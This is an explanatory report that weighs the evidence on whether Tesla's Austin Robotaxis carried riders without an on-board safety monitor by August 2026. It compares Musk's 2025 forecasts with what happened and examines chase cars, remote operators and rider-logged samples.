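# Evidence that Tesla's Austin Robotaxis ran without supervision in August 2026

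## The Austin Robotaxi service and the ways people supervise it

Engadget reported on 20 August 2026, in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, that every Tesla Robotaxi in Austin, Texas, appeared to be carrying riders with no Tesla employee on board. The claim came through The Verge from Robotaxi Tracker, a crowdsourced website, and not from Tesla. The site logged 170 rides in 54 cars over two weeks, and its creator, Ethan McKanna, found no supervised ride among them.

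Tesla's ride-hailing service, Robotaxi, opened in Austin on 22 June 2025 with a handful of cars in limited parts of the city, and by May 2026 it had spread to Dallas and Houston, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla also sells rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, but it lacks the approvals for autonomous rides there, so a driver sits at the wheel.

The cars that carried the public in August 2026 were Model Ys that Tesla owns and operates. Tesla's *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan* (2026), a manual for police and fire crews, describes gold Robotaxi lettering on the bodywork and an extra camera in the front grille, so a person in the street can tell a Robotaxi from a privately owned Model Y, at least up close. The Cybercab, Tesla's two-seat taxi without a steering wheel or pedals, joined the service in September.

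To book a ride, a person enters a destination in the Robotaxi app, reviews the fare and waiting time, and confirms. When the car arrives, the rider checks its licence plate against the one in the app, gets in, fastens the seatbelt and taps a start button. During the trip, the rider can ask the car to pull over or call for support. Tesla's help page, *Robotaxi*, lists these steps. Outsiders can also use the plates to tell one Model Y from another, and so count cars as well as rides.

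The app accepts only destinations inside the service area, which Tesla draws on the app's map and can redraw at any time. Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* reports that Tesla was extending the Austin area to the northern suburbs of Round Rock and Cedar Park in early December 2026. The service area is much smaller than the operational design domain, the conditions in which the software should be able to drive. For Robotaxi, Tesla includes all public roads in that domain, from freeways to rural lanes, by day and night and in light or moderate rain, fog and snow.

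### Partial and high automation

*SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), a chart from the vehicle engineering standards body SAE International, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. Levels 2 and 4 are relevant to the Austin service. At Level 2, partial automation, the car steers and controls its own speed, but the human in the driver's seat is still driving, even with both feet off the pedals, and "must constantly supervise". At Level 4, high automation, the system does all the driving, operates only in limited conditions, and never requires a human to take over. The chart gives a local driverless taxi, which may or may not have pedals and a steering wheel, as an example of Level 4.

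What separates the two is who deals with trouble. If a Level 2 system misreads a junction, the human has to catch the mistake. A Level 4 system has to handle its own failures, which usually means bringing the car to a safe stop, or in regulators' language reaching a "minimal risk condition". (Level 3 lies in between: the human may stop supervising but must drive when the system asks.)

Tesla's Full Self-Driving, the software it sells to car owners, requires human supervision, which makes it Level 2. The company claims Level 4 for Robotaxi. According to its manual for first responders, a Robotaxi with a hardware or connection fault flashes its hazard lights rapidly and tries to pull over at the nearest safe place, which is consistent with Level 4. In January 2026, Tesla used a single app listing to advertise "autonomous" service in Austin and "non-autonomous" rides in the Bay Area, where a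 safety driver used the supervised software.

Texas law uses the same standard. Since 28 May 2026, a company has needed state authorisation to carry passengers commercially without a human driver in vehicles capable of Level 4 or Level 5. According to the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*, the company must acknowledge a written statement that its vehicles can, among other things, obey traffic law and reach a minimal risk condition if the driving system fails. The department does not list a driving test among its requirements. There is no city permit either, because Texas cities cannot regulate these cars, according to the City of Austin's *Autonomous Vehicles* page.

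SAE International's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines a level of driving automation by the roles that the design assigns to the human and the system, regardless of what either actually does. An onlooker therefore can't tell the level just by watching the car. A driver who ignores the road while cruise control is on still has the role of driver. By the same logic, an empty driver's seat does not turn a Level 2 system into a Level 4 one.

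A car with an attentive employee inside is harder to classify. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the standard, gives the rule that anyone expected to pay attention is still driving. By that rule, a Robotaxi whose safety monitor is there to catch its errors looks much like Level 2. Tesla could reply that the design does not need the monitor, who is there only while the company gathers evidence. An observer on the street cannot tell which description is right. Removing the monitor is informative because it shows that Tesla no longer relies on a person in the car to step in, although it may still rely on people elsewhere.

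### Where the supervising human can be

A person in the driver's seat has the wheel and both pedals, can act as fast as any alert driver, and is visible to everyone. Tesla uses this arrangement in the Bay Area and has also used it in Texas. TechRadar's September 2025 article *Anyone with an iPhone in the US can now download the Tesla* reports that the company moved its safety driver into the driver's seat as it enlarged the service area.

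In the first months in Austin, the monitor usually sat in the front passenger seat. Molla, in *Tesla Robotaxi waitlist now open to all*, described a monitor in that seat in the same month as TechRadar's article, so the practice either varied from ride to ride or was changing. From that seat, the monitor's main power is to stop the car. Not Tesla App's *First Look at Tesla's Robotaxi App and Its Features* mentions a "Stop in Lane" control that riders do not get, and ArenaEV, in *New data reveals how often Tesla's Robotaxis hit trouble*, describes the monitor as sitting with a finger on a switch that stops the car instantly. But a monitor with no pedals can't accelerate out of the way of a truck, and stopping dead in a moving lane is also risky. A passer-by can't tell whether the person in that seat is an employee or a rider.

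Riders can't take the place of a safety monitor. BGR's article *Tesla's Robotaxis No Longer Have Safety Drivers In This US City* relayed a report that the software ignores a passenger who pulls at the steering wheel.

The supervising human may also sit in another vehicle. A chase car is a second, staffed Tesla that follows the Robotaxi. Observers noticed one in January 2026 behind one of the first public rides without a monitor. Its crew can watch the Robotaxi and walk up to it once it has stopped, but what else they can do is guesswork. BGR raised the possibility that they can also take remote control, but nobody had officially confirmed what the second car was for. An unmarked Model Y is easy to overlook in Austin, and a rider would have to look back and notice the same car following through several turns.

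Other people supervise remotely, and it matters a great deal whether they advise the software or drive the vehicle. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, told Senator Edward Markey that remote staff at the self-driving truck company Aurora may only offer information or advice, which the truck's software follows if it finds a safe way to do so. Waymo, Tesla's largest rival, gave Markey a similar account of its taxis, saying that advice usually arrives within seconds of a car's request and that the software stays in charge throughout. Staff who only respond to requests are of little use against a mistake that the software doesn't detect, because it won't request help.

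Remote driving, or teleoperation, puts a distant person in direct control of steering and speed. Tesla told Senator Edward J. Markey in a letter that it allows this as a last resort, at no more than 10 mph. A remote driver limited to that speed can move a stuck car out of a junction but cannot keep a car travelling at 40 mph from hitting something. The time a command takes to reach the car is unknown. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Markey's office on the companies' answers, states that Tesla supplied no figures for this delay.

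The car's screens give riders some clues about remote supervision. An orange indicator appears when the cabin microphone is on and a green one when the cabin camera is on, and the rear screen shows when support staff have connected. Tesla's *Robotaxi Rider Privacy Notice* limits use of the cabin camera during a ride to support requests, checks on who is in the car, and emergencies that need an operator. A remote worker helping the car around roadworks needs the road-facing cameras instead, so unlit cabin indicators are weak evidence that nobody is helping remotely. The front screen may be a better guide. It shows the words SELF-DRIVING in blue while the software is in charge. Tesla's manual presents "remotely moves the vehicle" and "re-engages Autonomous Mode" as alternatives, which suggests that the words would disappear while a remote employee drove, though a rider would have to be watching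 that corner of the screen at the time to notice.

| Where the person is | What the person can do | How fast | Can a rider notice? | Can a passer-by notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's seat | Steer, brake, accelerate | Normal human reaction time | Yes | Yes |
| Front passenger seat | Stop the car | Almost at once | Yes | Sees a person, but can't tell monitor from rider |
| Chase car | Watch; reach the car after it stops; anything more is unconfirmed | Unknown | Only by looking back and recognising it | Only if both cars are in view |
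| Remote desk, advice only | Answer the software's questions, suggest a path | Seconds, once the car has asked (Waymo's account) | Not reliably | No |
| Remote desk, direct control | Steer and set speed, up to 10 mph at Tesla | Unknown delay | Perhaps, from the front screen | Hardly; a slow car is a hint at most |

Tesla and the people who track its cars call a ride "unsupervised" when there is no safety monitor in the car, although the word suggests that nobody is supervising the car at all. Engadget's article uses "full driverless", "autonomously" and "unsupervised" interchangeably, but the logs behind it record only that nobody from Tesla was on board. The Next Web used a similar headline, *Tesla's Austin robotaxis are now fully driverless, tracking shows*, but explained that the remote operator remains when the person in the car is removed.

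Suppose a nurse books a Robotaxi home from the hospital, and it arrives with both front seats empty. Halfway home, it reaches a lane closed for roadworks, waits about ten seconds, then drives slowly around the cones. Another Model Y has been two cars behind since the hospital. After she gets out, the ride is logged as unsupervised.

The entry is correct, because she could see that nobody was in the driver's seat or the front passenger seat. But in those ten seconds the software may have found its own way past the cones, a remote worker may have suggested a path, or that worker may have steered the car at walking pace. Unless she was studying the front screen, all three would have looked the same to her. The Model Y behind may have carried a Tesla crew or a neighbour. A thousand more logs like hers would make it very certain that the front seats were empty, but they would not help establish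 whether Tesla staff were following the car or assisting it remotely.

### What Tesla discloses

Tesla did not publish fleet data in August 2026 and usually did not answer questions from the press, as The Next Web noted. To calculate what share of the Austin fleet ran without a monitor, outsiders had to work out both the number of monitor-free cars and the size of the fleet themselves. Tesla also does not disclose how often remote staff step in or how many cars each of them covers.

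*Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Compton, 2026) reported the official mileage total that Tesla gave investors in July. A few busy cars or many rarely used ones could have produced that total, and it doesn't show how many other cars still had a monitor.

The state register of automated vehicles lists many more Teslas, but it is easy to misread. A copy of the register on 1 September, in Platform Aeronaut's *Tesla Robotaxi* (2026), lists 314 Tesla vehicles (269 Model Ys and 45 Cybercabs). That is almost six times the 54 cars in McKanna's Austin count, but the register covers all of Texas, and an entry does not show where a car operates or whether it has begun to carry riders, as the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 cautioned in *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026). An entry also does not show that a car runs with nobody inside. Avride, another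 self-driving company, had 317 vehicles on the register in May, according to Quartz (2026), but its *First Responder Interaction Plan* describes "continuous human supervision" in both Dallas and Austin and says that neither deployment has approval to run without a driver.

In August, people outside Tesla were working from riders' logs, licence plates and videos. Tesla has disclosed somewhat more since then. Its first Robotaxi safety report breaks down the miles driven without a monitor by city from 22 January to 18 October 2026, and 凤凰网 gives the Dallas figure as 608,130, second only to Austin. These figures count miles rather than cars. In December Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles, but Kothari could not establish whether the total included supervised driving.

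## Tesla's 2025 promises to remove the safety monitors

Engadget compared the August 2026 news with an earlier promise by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, that the entire fleet would drop its safety drivers by the end of 2025. How late Tesla was depends on what Musk promised. He made several forecasts during 2025, covering anything from some cars in Austin to half the population of the United States, and news reports sometimes stated them more broadly than he had.

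### "No one in the car" by June

On Tesla's earnings call of 29 January 2025, Musk said that the company would start a paid service in Austin in June with "unsupervised, no one in the car, full self-driving" (transcript in Steiner, 2025, *Elon Musk reveals massive plans for Tesla and Optimus*). He compared this with Tesla's factory in Fremont, California, where he said new cars already drove themselves, empty, from the end of the production line to a parking spot. Taxis carry riders, so "no one" can't be quite literal, but it plainly rules out an employee in any seat. Later in the call, Musk said he was "very confident" that Tesla would release unsupervised driving in Austin and several other American cities by the end of the year.

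Musk kept to the June date on the next earnings call, on 22 April. He said Tesla was on track to offer paid rides "fully autonomously" in Austin in June and in other US cities by year-end (Rev, *Tesla Q1 2025 Earnings Call*, 2025). He repeated the phrase "no one in the car", but this time as a condition. Once paid rides worked that way in one city, he said, Tesla could expand them widely. *Elon Musk says first Tesla robotaxis in Austin will be a fleet* (Mathews, 2025) reported the same day that the service would begin with 10 to 20 Model Ys.

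Musk was more specific about supervision in a May interview, saying that the cars would operate without a human safety driver and that Tesla employees would monitor them remotely, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Tesla robotaxis will be on Austin roads this June, says Elon Musk*. So a month before the launch, Tesla still planned to keep all supervising staff outside the cars.

Hetzner (2025), in *Tesla robotaxi finally launches but hiccups include long wait times*, reported that when the service opened on 22 June, employees sat in the front passenger seat at all times as safety monitors. It was unclear what control they had or whether anyone was operating the cars remotely. Most of the passengers were Tesla-friendly influencers the company had invited, many from out of town, who paid a flat $4.20 for short trips in southern Austin. Tesla published no figures for the day, but Ashok Elluswamy,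 who led the programme, posted a photograph of the control room in which a screen showed 112 rides and 499 miles.

On one of those rides, Rob Maurer, a former Tesla podcaster, was in the back seat when the car began a left turn, swerved back towards its original path and ended up on the wrong side of a double yellow line. Maurer saw no oncoming vehicles and did not consider it a safety issue, though the driver behind honked.

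Tesla had missed its first deadline under the wording it used in January, but had met it if the cars only needed to be "driverless". A photo caption in *Elon Musk launches Tesla robotaxi service in Austin with $4.20 flat fee* (Condon, 2025) used that word, which was accurate in that nobody sat in the driver's seat.

### What a monitor was for

On 14 July, the day Tesla enlarged the Austin service area, Joe Tegtmeyer was on a 42-minute ride when the car reached a railway crossing as a train approached. He wrote on X that the car "did not see that" and that the monitor had to stop it until the train had passed (Hetzner, 2025, *'Elon is gambling'*).

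Tegtmeyer is a fairly good witness. He was in the car, described the ride the same day, and had no evident wish to embarrass Tesla. He called the ride almost perfect and wanted the company to add more cars to the ten or so on the road. He could observe that the monitor intervened, but he inferred that the car had missed the crossing altogether. The car might have braked a moment later, though a monitor can't safely wait to see whether it will.

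The incident also shows that a stop button's usefulness depends on where the car is. The monitor had to recognise the mistake early enough to stop the car before the tracks, because stopping on them would have been terrible.

Elias Martinez, who runs the FSD Community Tracker, a crowdsourced log of Full Self-Driving's errors, told Hetzner that such problems were too common for Tesla to have launched even ten cars. At the time, his volunteers were recording a critical disengagement, meaning that the driver had to take over, about every 340 miles. At that rate, the Robotaxis would have had one or two in the 499 miles they drove on launch day. The comparison is rough because the volunteers drove their own cars, probably with an older version of the software, and a driver who takes over never learns whether it was necessary.

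On the July earnings call, nine days after the railway incident, Musk forecast autonomous ride-hailing for "about half the population of the US" by the end of the year. Insurance Journal's *Tesla's Robotaxi Falls Short With Long Waits and Stalled Rides* (2026) quotes him as saying "probably", and Fortune (2025) reports that the forecast was also subject to regulatory approval. The forecast was about how many people would live where Tesla offered rides. It included no date for removing the monitors, and Fortune listed the timing of their removal among the questions the call left unanswered. The monitors still affect expansion, because Tesla needs more staff to run a larger fleet as long as every car needs an employee on board.

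### The end-of-year forecasts

On September 1, Tesla extended the Austin service to highways and put an employee in the driver's seat for those trips. In a statement quoted by ArenaEV (2025), Tesla said it did this only for trips that involved highway driving, as a "self-imposed cautious first step". A rider's post from the same day describes an employee at the wheel as the car headed onto the freeway. Tesla's rule would explain why reports from that month place the monitor in different seats.

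Electrek's *Tesla moves ‘Robotaxi’ safety monitor from passenger to driver’s seat* suggested another motive. A Texas law on automated vehicles, Senate Bill 2807, took effect the same day, and Tesla could avoid its requirements for driverless cars by putting an employee at the wheel and treating the service as Level 2. The timing fits, but the other evidence favours Tesla's explanation. Monitors stayed in the passenger seat on ordinary streets, where the law also applied, and Texas did not require companies to hold an authorisation until May 2026.

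Tesla North's *Tesla Robotaxis to Lose Safety Drivers by End of 2025, Says Musk* (2025) reported an exchange between Musk and a new user of the Robotaxi app in early September. The user posted that their first ride had a safety driver behind the wheel. Musk replied that the driver was there only for the first few months, "to be extra safe", and added, "Should be no safety driver by end of year." He did not specify a city or how much of the fleet he meant. If the ride was in the Bay Area, where every car had a driver at the wheel, his answer would cover California too.

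Musk was more careful on the earnings call of 22 October. An investor asked when the safety drivers would go, and Musk gave three different answers within about a minute, according to AlphaStreet's *Tesla Inc (TSLA) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). He first said he expected to have none "in at least large parts of Austin" by the end of the year. He then said there would be none at all "at least in parts of Austin" within a few months. Finally, he said he expected "no safety drivers in the car in Austin within a few months", without limiting the claim to parts of the city. Elluswamy added that Tesla was on track to take the person out of the car altogether, "starting with Austin".

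Engadget's phrase "entire fleet" appears in neither the September post nor the October answers. It is a fair paraphrase of the post, which set no limits, but it overstates what Musk told investors seven weeks later, when he firmly committed only to parts of one city.

"Safety driver" is also ambiguous. Most monitors in Austin sat in the passenger seat, so on a narrow reading most of the cars had no safety driver to remove. Elluswamy took advantage of this when he told investors that the Austin fleet had covered more than 250,000 miles with nobody in the driver's seat, without mentioning the highway trips. But his remark about taking the person out altogether leaves little doubt that the company's forecast included monitors in the passenger seat.

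Musk said on the October call that Tesla was keeping monitors out of caution. Its goal was to be "paranoid", he said, because a single accident would be front-page news around the world. He would want a monitor in each new city, probably for about three months, even if regulators did not require one, in case a difficult junction or another local quirk made one trip in 10,000 go wrong.

Checking that standard takes many trips. If one trip in 10,000 goes badly wrong, a fleet has about a 37% chance of completing 10,000 trips without such a failure. Bringing that chance down to 5% takes about 30,000 trips, or almost nine months at the launch-day pace of 112 rides a day. A larger fleet would get there sooner, but three months is short for a service that starts with a dozen cars.

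The service relied partly on the monitors to stay safe, whereas "extra safe" suggests a backup that the car seldom needs. At the rate Martinez's volunteers recorded, someone would have had to take over more than 700 times in 250,000 miles, and Elluswamy said on the October call that the Robotaxis and customers' cars ran mostly the same software. The monitors' role in safety would have been more than occasional even if the true number was a tenth of that.

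Musk repeated the year-end forecast in November, according to Teslarati (2025), and again on 9 December at a hackathon held by his AI company xAI. He said that unsupervised driving was "pretty much solved" and that in about three weeks there would be Robotaxis in Austin "with no one in them", not even in the passenger seat. This was his narrowest promise yet, since two or three cars would be enough to fulfil it. Jalopnik's *Elon Musk Says Tesla Robotaxis Without Safety Monitors Are Now Testing* nevertheless reported it as a plan to remove the monitors from Tesla's robotaxis by the end of the year, without saying that some cars might keep theirs.

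### The empty cars of December

Five days later, on Sunday 14 December, a user of X posted a video of a Model Y driving through Austin with nobody inside. Observers spotted at least two such cars, with different licence plates, according to CleanTechnica's *Two Driverless Teslas Testing In Austin Caught On Camera* (2025). Musk confirmed it that day: "Testing is underway with no occupants in the car." The video and Musk's matching statement are good evidence that Tesla was testing empty cars in Austin.

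NewsNation's *Tesla robotaxis now test driving in Austin without humans on board* described the robotaxis as "operating without anyone inside", which readers could easily take as a description of the whole service. Briefly's *Elon Musk says Tesla is now testing driverless robotaxis* reports that several people who saw the video ordered a car through the app to see whether it would have a monitor, and it did. Gizmodo pointed out that the test cars, which had no monitors, also carried no passengers.

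Earlier in 2025, Tesla had sent one new car on public roads from the factory to a local buyer with nobody in it, which Electrek called a stunt. The December tests were a larger step because they involved more than one car and Tesla evidently meant to continue them.

Running an empty test car on a city street is a real achievement, but nobody on board can intervene if it misjudges a railway crossing. People in the train and in other cars face the same danger whether or not the test car has a passenger. Electrek's *Tesla Robotaxi spotted without a safety driver in Austin* (2025) accepted that Tesla must have gained confidence in its software, but objected that the company had published no data to justify it. Electrek estimated that the Austin cars had crashed about once every 62,000 miles even with monitors on board. Steven Shladover, who researches automated vehicles at the University of California,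 Berkeley, called the lack of a safety driver "a big safety concern" in Self Driving Cars 360's *Tesla starts testing robotaxis in Austin without safety monitors*.

Carrying the public is harder than testing, mainly because Tesla gives up control over the trip. In a test, the company can pick the route, time and weather, repeat a loop the car has driven before, and call the car back if it starts to rain. Paying riders choose destinations anywhere in the service area. They may wait on the wrong side of the street, leave a door open, or change their minds halfway. If the car stops because its software can't handle a situation, it holds up traffic, and if a passenger is inside, someone also has to get that person out safely, perhaps on a fast road at night.

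The two also leave different evidence. A passer-by sees an empty car for a few seconds, while a rider can observe the whole trip. Once any member of the public can order a car, outsiders can also sample the service repeatedly, which they cannot do with tests that Tesla schedules privately.

Later in December, Musk and Elluswamy took rides. According to Teslarati, Musk wrote that a car with no monitor had driven him all around Austin, but he was in the front passenger seat, where a monitor would normally sit. Elluswamy's two-minute video is better evidence because he filmed from the back, with both front seats empty. Both men were company insiders on trips they had arranged, so their rides should be counted as tests.

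With two days of 2025 left, Sherwood News' *Tesla has two days to remove Robotaxi safety drivers in Austin* found no sign that Tesla was about to remove the monitors. On 31 December Tesla had still not announced a driverless service in Austin, according to Interactive Brokers' *Elon Musk Teases Tesla Cybercab Scale-Up As Robotaxi Push Accelerates* (2025). The table compares each forecast with the situation on that day. Two of the forecasts concern the size of the service. Musk said on the October call that he expected it to cover eight to ten metropolitan areas, and the same month he forecast "500 or more" cars in Austin, as Insurance Journal later reported.

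| When Musk said it | Promise | Deadline | Position on 31 December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January, earnings call | Paid rides in Austin with "no one in the car" | June 2025 | Missed; public rides still had a monitor |
| 29 January, earnings call | Unsupervised driving in Austin and several other US cities | End of 2025 | Missed; no city had it |
| 23 July, earnings call | Autonomous ride-hailing for about half the US population, if regulators approved | End of 2025 | Missed; rides only in Austin and the Bay Area, all with staff on board |
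| Early September, post on X | "No safety driver", no place named | End of 2025 | Missed |
| 22 October, earnings call | No safety drivers in "at least large parts of Austin" | End of 2025 | Missed |
| 22 October, earnings call | Robotaxi in about eight to ten metropolitan areas | End of 2025 | Missed; two areas |
| October | "500 or more" cars in the Austin area | End of 2025 | Missed; Robotaxi Tracker had counted 31 by mid-December |
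| 9 December, xAI hackathon | Some Robotaxis in Austin with "no one in them" | About 30 December | Empty test cars and rides by insiders; no public rides |

Tesla appears to have kept the September version of its promise in Austin in August 2026, more than seven months late, but has yet to keep it in the Bay Area. It met the December version about three weeks late, when the first public rides without a monitor took place on 22 January 2026, though that forecast could be considered early if empty test cars count. The October version is harder to date. TTNews' *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Drivers Start in Austin* (2026) reported that only "a few" cars ran without monitors in January, so it was too soon to claim that any large part of the city had no safety drivers.

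## January 2026: the first public rides with no monitor in the car

On 22 January 2026, X user TSLA99T posted a video from the back seat of a Tesla at a red light. The driver's seat was empty, and the user wrote that the car was a Robotaxi without a safety monitor. Musk shared the post and announced that Tesla had "just started" Robotaxi drives in Austin "with no safety monitor in the car". Gizmodo (2026) described TSLA99T as a Tesla enthusiast, and TTNews reported that the video came from a former Tesla AI engineer, though both may be true.

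Investors reacted before anyone could check that the cars had no monitor. Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026), time-stamped 1:38 p.m. in Austin, reports that Tesla's shares had risen by as much as 4% and that Uber's and Lyft's had dropped more than 3% before recovering some of the loss.

### What Tesla announced

Musk didn't say in his post how many cars were running without a monitor, so the post would have been true even if there were only one. Some readers took it to cover many more. InsideEVs (2026), for example, reported that Musk had confirmed the taxi service was "now operating without anybody in the car apart from passengers", which sounds like the whole fleet. Tesla's official account called the rides "full unsupervised", according to SlashGear's *This City Is Letting Tesla's Robotaxis Drive Unsupervised*, but that didn't clarify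 the number of cars either.

In a post the same day, Elluswamy wrote that Tesla would begin by adding "a few unsupervised vehicles" to a fleet that otherwise still had safety monitors, and that their share would grow. Most people who ordered a Robotaxi that week should therefore have expected an employee in the car. Elluswamy also described the rides as "now publicly available in Austin", as quoted in Supercar Blondie's *Tesla makes history in Austin with first public Robotaxi rides* (2026), whereas Musk did not specify in his post who could get one.

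On Tesla's earnings call of 28 January, Musk called the rides without a monitor "randomly selected paid rides" (transcript in MarketBeat's *Tesla Q4 2025 Earnings Report*, 2026). But of the two riders whose videos circulated on the first day, one had apparently worked for Tesla and the other, Joe Tegtmeyer, was a well-known fan of the company. Gizmodo suspected that Tesla was giving previews to loyal influencers and asked the company whether any paying customer had received such a ride, but had no answer when it published. The suspicion is reasonable but hard to test. Fans take more rides than other people and are much more likely to post about them, so even a random selection would probably have produced a fan's video first.

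Tesla said little about what had changed in the cars. Elluswamy told investors that his engineers had worked through a "long tail of issues" by the end of 2025. Hurd (2026), in *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin ‘Without Safety Monitors’ Are Accompanied by Cars*, pointed to a feature in the version of Full Self-Driving that Tesla sells to car owners. The software used to hand control to the driver and shut down after certain errors, but it now keeps trying to recover while it waits for the driver. A driverless taxi needs a similar feature because nobody is in the driver's seat to take over, but Tesla did not say that this feature allowed it to remove the monitors.

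### The black Model Y

Tegtmeyer, whose monitor had stopped the car at a railway crossing the previous July, filmed his ride on 22 January. In the video he points out "a chase car" behind the Robotaxi and adds, "I think they're using that for validation." The second car, a black Model Y, followed the Robotaxi for the whole ride, according to Martins (2026), in *Elon Musk claims Tesla robotaxis are now driving without safety monitors*. Musk and Tesla both shared the video, but neither explained what the black car was for.

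Tegtmeyer had the best view of anyone outside Tesla, and he was again reporting something unfavourable to his favourite company. He knew first-hand that a car was following him, but he was guessing at its purpose and said so.

Electrek's *Tesla didn’t remove the Robotaxi ‘safety monitor’* left much less room for doubt. It described two Robotaxis in the video, each with a black Tesla close behind, and argued that the black cars "undoubtedly" carried safety monitors who were ready to intervene. It concluded that Tesla had simply moved its monitors into the second car. Other outlets repeated this with variations, and Hurd wrote of a chase car or chase cars. Landymore, in *There’s Reportedly a Car Secretly Following Every Tesla Robotaxi*, described two black Teslas behind a single red Robotaxi, and may have misread Electrek's description. The word "secretly" also seems wrong, since Musk himself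 shared the video with his followers. All of this coverage relies on one rider's video from one day, so the number of outlets doesn't make the claim better confirmed.

Electrek was probably right that Tesla employees were in the black cars. A Tesla that follows a Robotaxi for an entire ride is not there by chance, and the company had kept a monitor in the car on every public ride until that week, so it would want someone close by. Musk later confirmed in passing that Tesla had been using chase cars.

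However, none of the articles identifies anyone inside the black cars or any equipment for controlling the Robotaxi. To stop the Robotaxi from behind, the crew would need a wireless stop button or remote controls. If they had either, Electrek's reading is essentially correct, and the rides were supervised much as before. Otherwise, the crew could call for help and reach the riders after a crash, but the software drove unsupervised until then.

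Even with a stop button, a monitor in a chase car has a harder job than one in the passenger seat. The Robotaxi blocks part of the view, so the crew may not see a child who steps out just in front of it unless they also have its camera feed. Someone also has to drive the chase car, and a reader commenting on Electrek's article noted that a lone employee would be watching over two cars at once. If both cars ran the same software, they might make the same mistake at the same time.

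Tegtmeyer's own explanation, validation, means checking that the system performs as intended. Visitors from the newsletter The Road to Autonomy saw Tesla cars built for that purpose at a depot in Austin in March, and the newsletter's *Field Report* describes Model Ys, Cybercabs and Cybertrucks fitted with lidar for "ground truth validation". Lidar is a laser scanner that measures distances directly, so engineers can check what the software worked out from its cameras against the lidar measurements. The extra sensors would make such a car recognisable from the outside.

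No description of the black Model Ys mentions a scanner. That counts a little against sensor validation, though reporters watching a phone video may have missed one or not thought it worth mentioning. Tegtmeyer may also have meant something looser, such as staff following the car and noting how it behaves, which they could do from an ordinary Model Y. The same crew could take notes and hold a stop button, so his guess and Electrek's claim could both be true.

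Electrek also asked why Tesla would need a trailing car if the system were ready, and noted that Waymo's taxis run without one. But it accepted that the chase cars were a temporary measure for testing, and a careful company might well use them for the first few days even if it expected no trouble. They do show that Tesla was not yet willing to send the Robotaxis out alone on 22 January, and "full unsupervised" was a poor description of a ride with a Tesla crew following a few metres behind.

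### David Moss's 42 rides

David Moss, a Tesla enthusiast known for long trips on Full Self-Driving, travelled to Austin to find a Robotaxi with no monitor. By 28 January he had taken 42 rides, all with a monitor in the car. Electrek's *Tesla’s ‘unsupervised’ Robotaxis vanish a week after pre-earnings announcement* (2026) quotes his post, "42 Tesla Robotaxi Rides, 42 L's", where an L is a loss. Gizmodo reported that he had taken 54 rides by that night and still had not found a car without a monitor.

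He is a credible witness because he wanted to find such a car, a video of one would have been popular, and he could hardly have overlooked a person in the front. The pace of the rides is also plausible. A winter storm reached Austin on 24 January and Tesla suspended the service for two days, so 42 rides in the five or six days after the announcement means at least ten per day of service. Twelve more rides in about a day is consistent with that rate.

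The reports differ on where the monitors sat. According to Gizmodo, all 42 were behind the wheel, but Moss wrote only that this was his fifth ride in a row with someone in the driver's seat. Electrek describes monitors in both front seats. Even five in a row is surprising, because Tesla had said in September that it put employees behind the wheel only for trips that included highways. Moss may have been taking highway trips, or Tesla may have been more careful after the ice. Either way, he was seeing closer supervision less than a week after the announcement.

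If Moss's rides had been a random sample of all Robotaxi rides in Austin that week, his 42 misses would put the share of rides with no monitor below about 7%, with 95% confidence. If that share was *p*, his chance of missing every time was (1 − *p*)^42, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 6.9%. With 54 misses, the limit drops to about 5.4%.

| Share of rides with no monitor | Chance of 42 misses in a row | Chance of 54 misses in a row |
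|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 12% | 6% |
| 2% | 43% | 34% |
| 1% | 66% | 58% |

It would therefore be unsurprising for Moss to take 42 rides without getting a car that had no monitor if only one ride in 50 was in such a car. It would be more surprising under the most natural reading of "a few" in Elluswamy's post. Landymore put the fleet at around 30 cars. If three of them had no monitor and were as busy as the others, they would have supplied a tenth of the rides, and Moss would have had about a 1% chance of missing them all 42 times. If only one car had no monitor, his chance of missing it would have been about a quarter.

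But his rides were not a random sample. Tesla decides where each car may go, and in March The Road to Autonomy found that cars without monitors were available only in a small part of the service area. Electrek reported the same month that only one such car was running at a time, also in a small section. If the January cars had similar limits, any ride Moss took elsewhere could not have been in a car without a monitor. If only ten of his 42 rides were inside the right area, the fact that all ten had monitors would rule out only an unmonitored share above about 26% there.

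The rides also weren't independent. Electrek noted that only a handful of Robotaxis seemed to be operating before the storm, so a rider who booked again soon after getting out may well have gotten the same car and the same monitor. The 42 rides could have covered only five or ten cars. Moss added that on every ride he saw four or five cars "mapping the area", which he thought could have been carrying passengers instead.

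Elluswamy told investors on 28 January that some customers had taken rides the previous week with no monitor in the car, and that the service "continues today". Moss rode all that day and found no such car, but a single passenger could have missed one elsewhere in the city. His search is equally consistent with Tesla offering the public very few monitor-free rides that week and with it offering none.

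Electrek went further and called the January rides a marketing stunt, "never to be repeated". It noted that Tesla announced them less than a week before its earnings report and just ahead of the storm, which made them harder to check. The earnings date is a believable motive for announcing early and the storm is a weak one, but neither is evidence of whether the rides took place. Electrek's prediction was also wrong. By mid-March, it had itself reported a Robotaxi running in Austin without a monitor, and The Road to Autonomy's staff had ridden in one.

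### When the chase cars disappeared

Musk gave the only date for the chase cars' withdrawal on the 28 January call. "I think maybe as of maybe yesterday or so," he said, Tesla no longer had "a chase car or anything like that". That would be around 27 January, five days after Tegtmeyer's ride. Later in the call, Musk repeated that there was "no follow car", and Elluswamy said the service was continuing "without any rear car or something like that".

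These remarks were the closest Tesla came to explaining the black Model Ys. Musk acknowledged that there had been chase cars but did not say who was in them or whether they could stop the Robotaxi. An investor had submitted a question about the chase cars in advance, but Travis Axelrod, Tesla's head of investor relations, skipped it, saying the call had already covered the subject.

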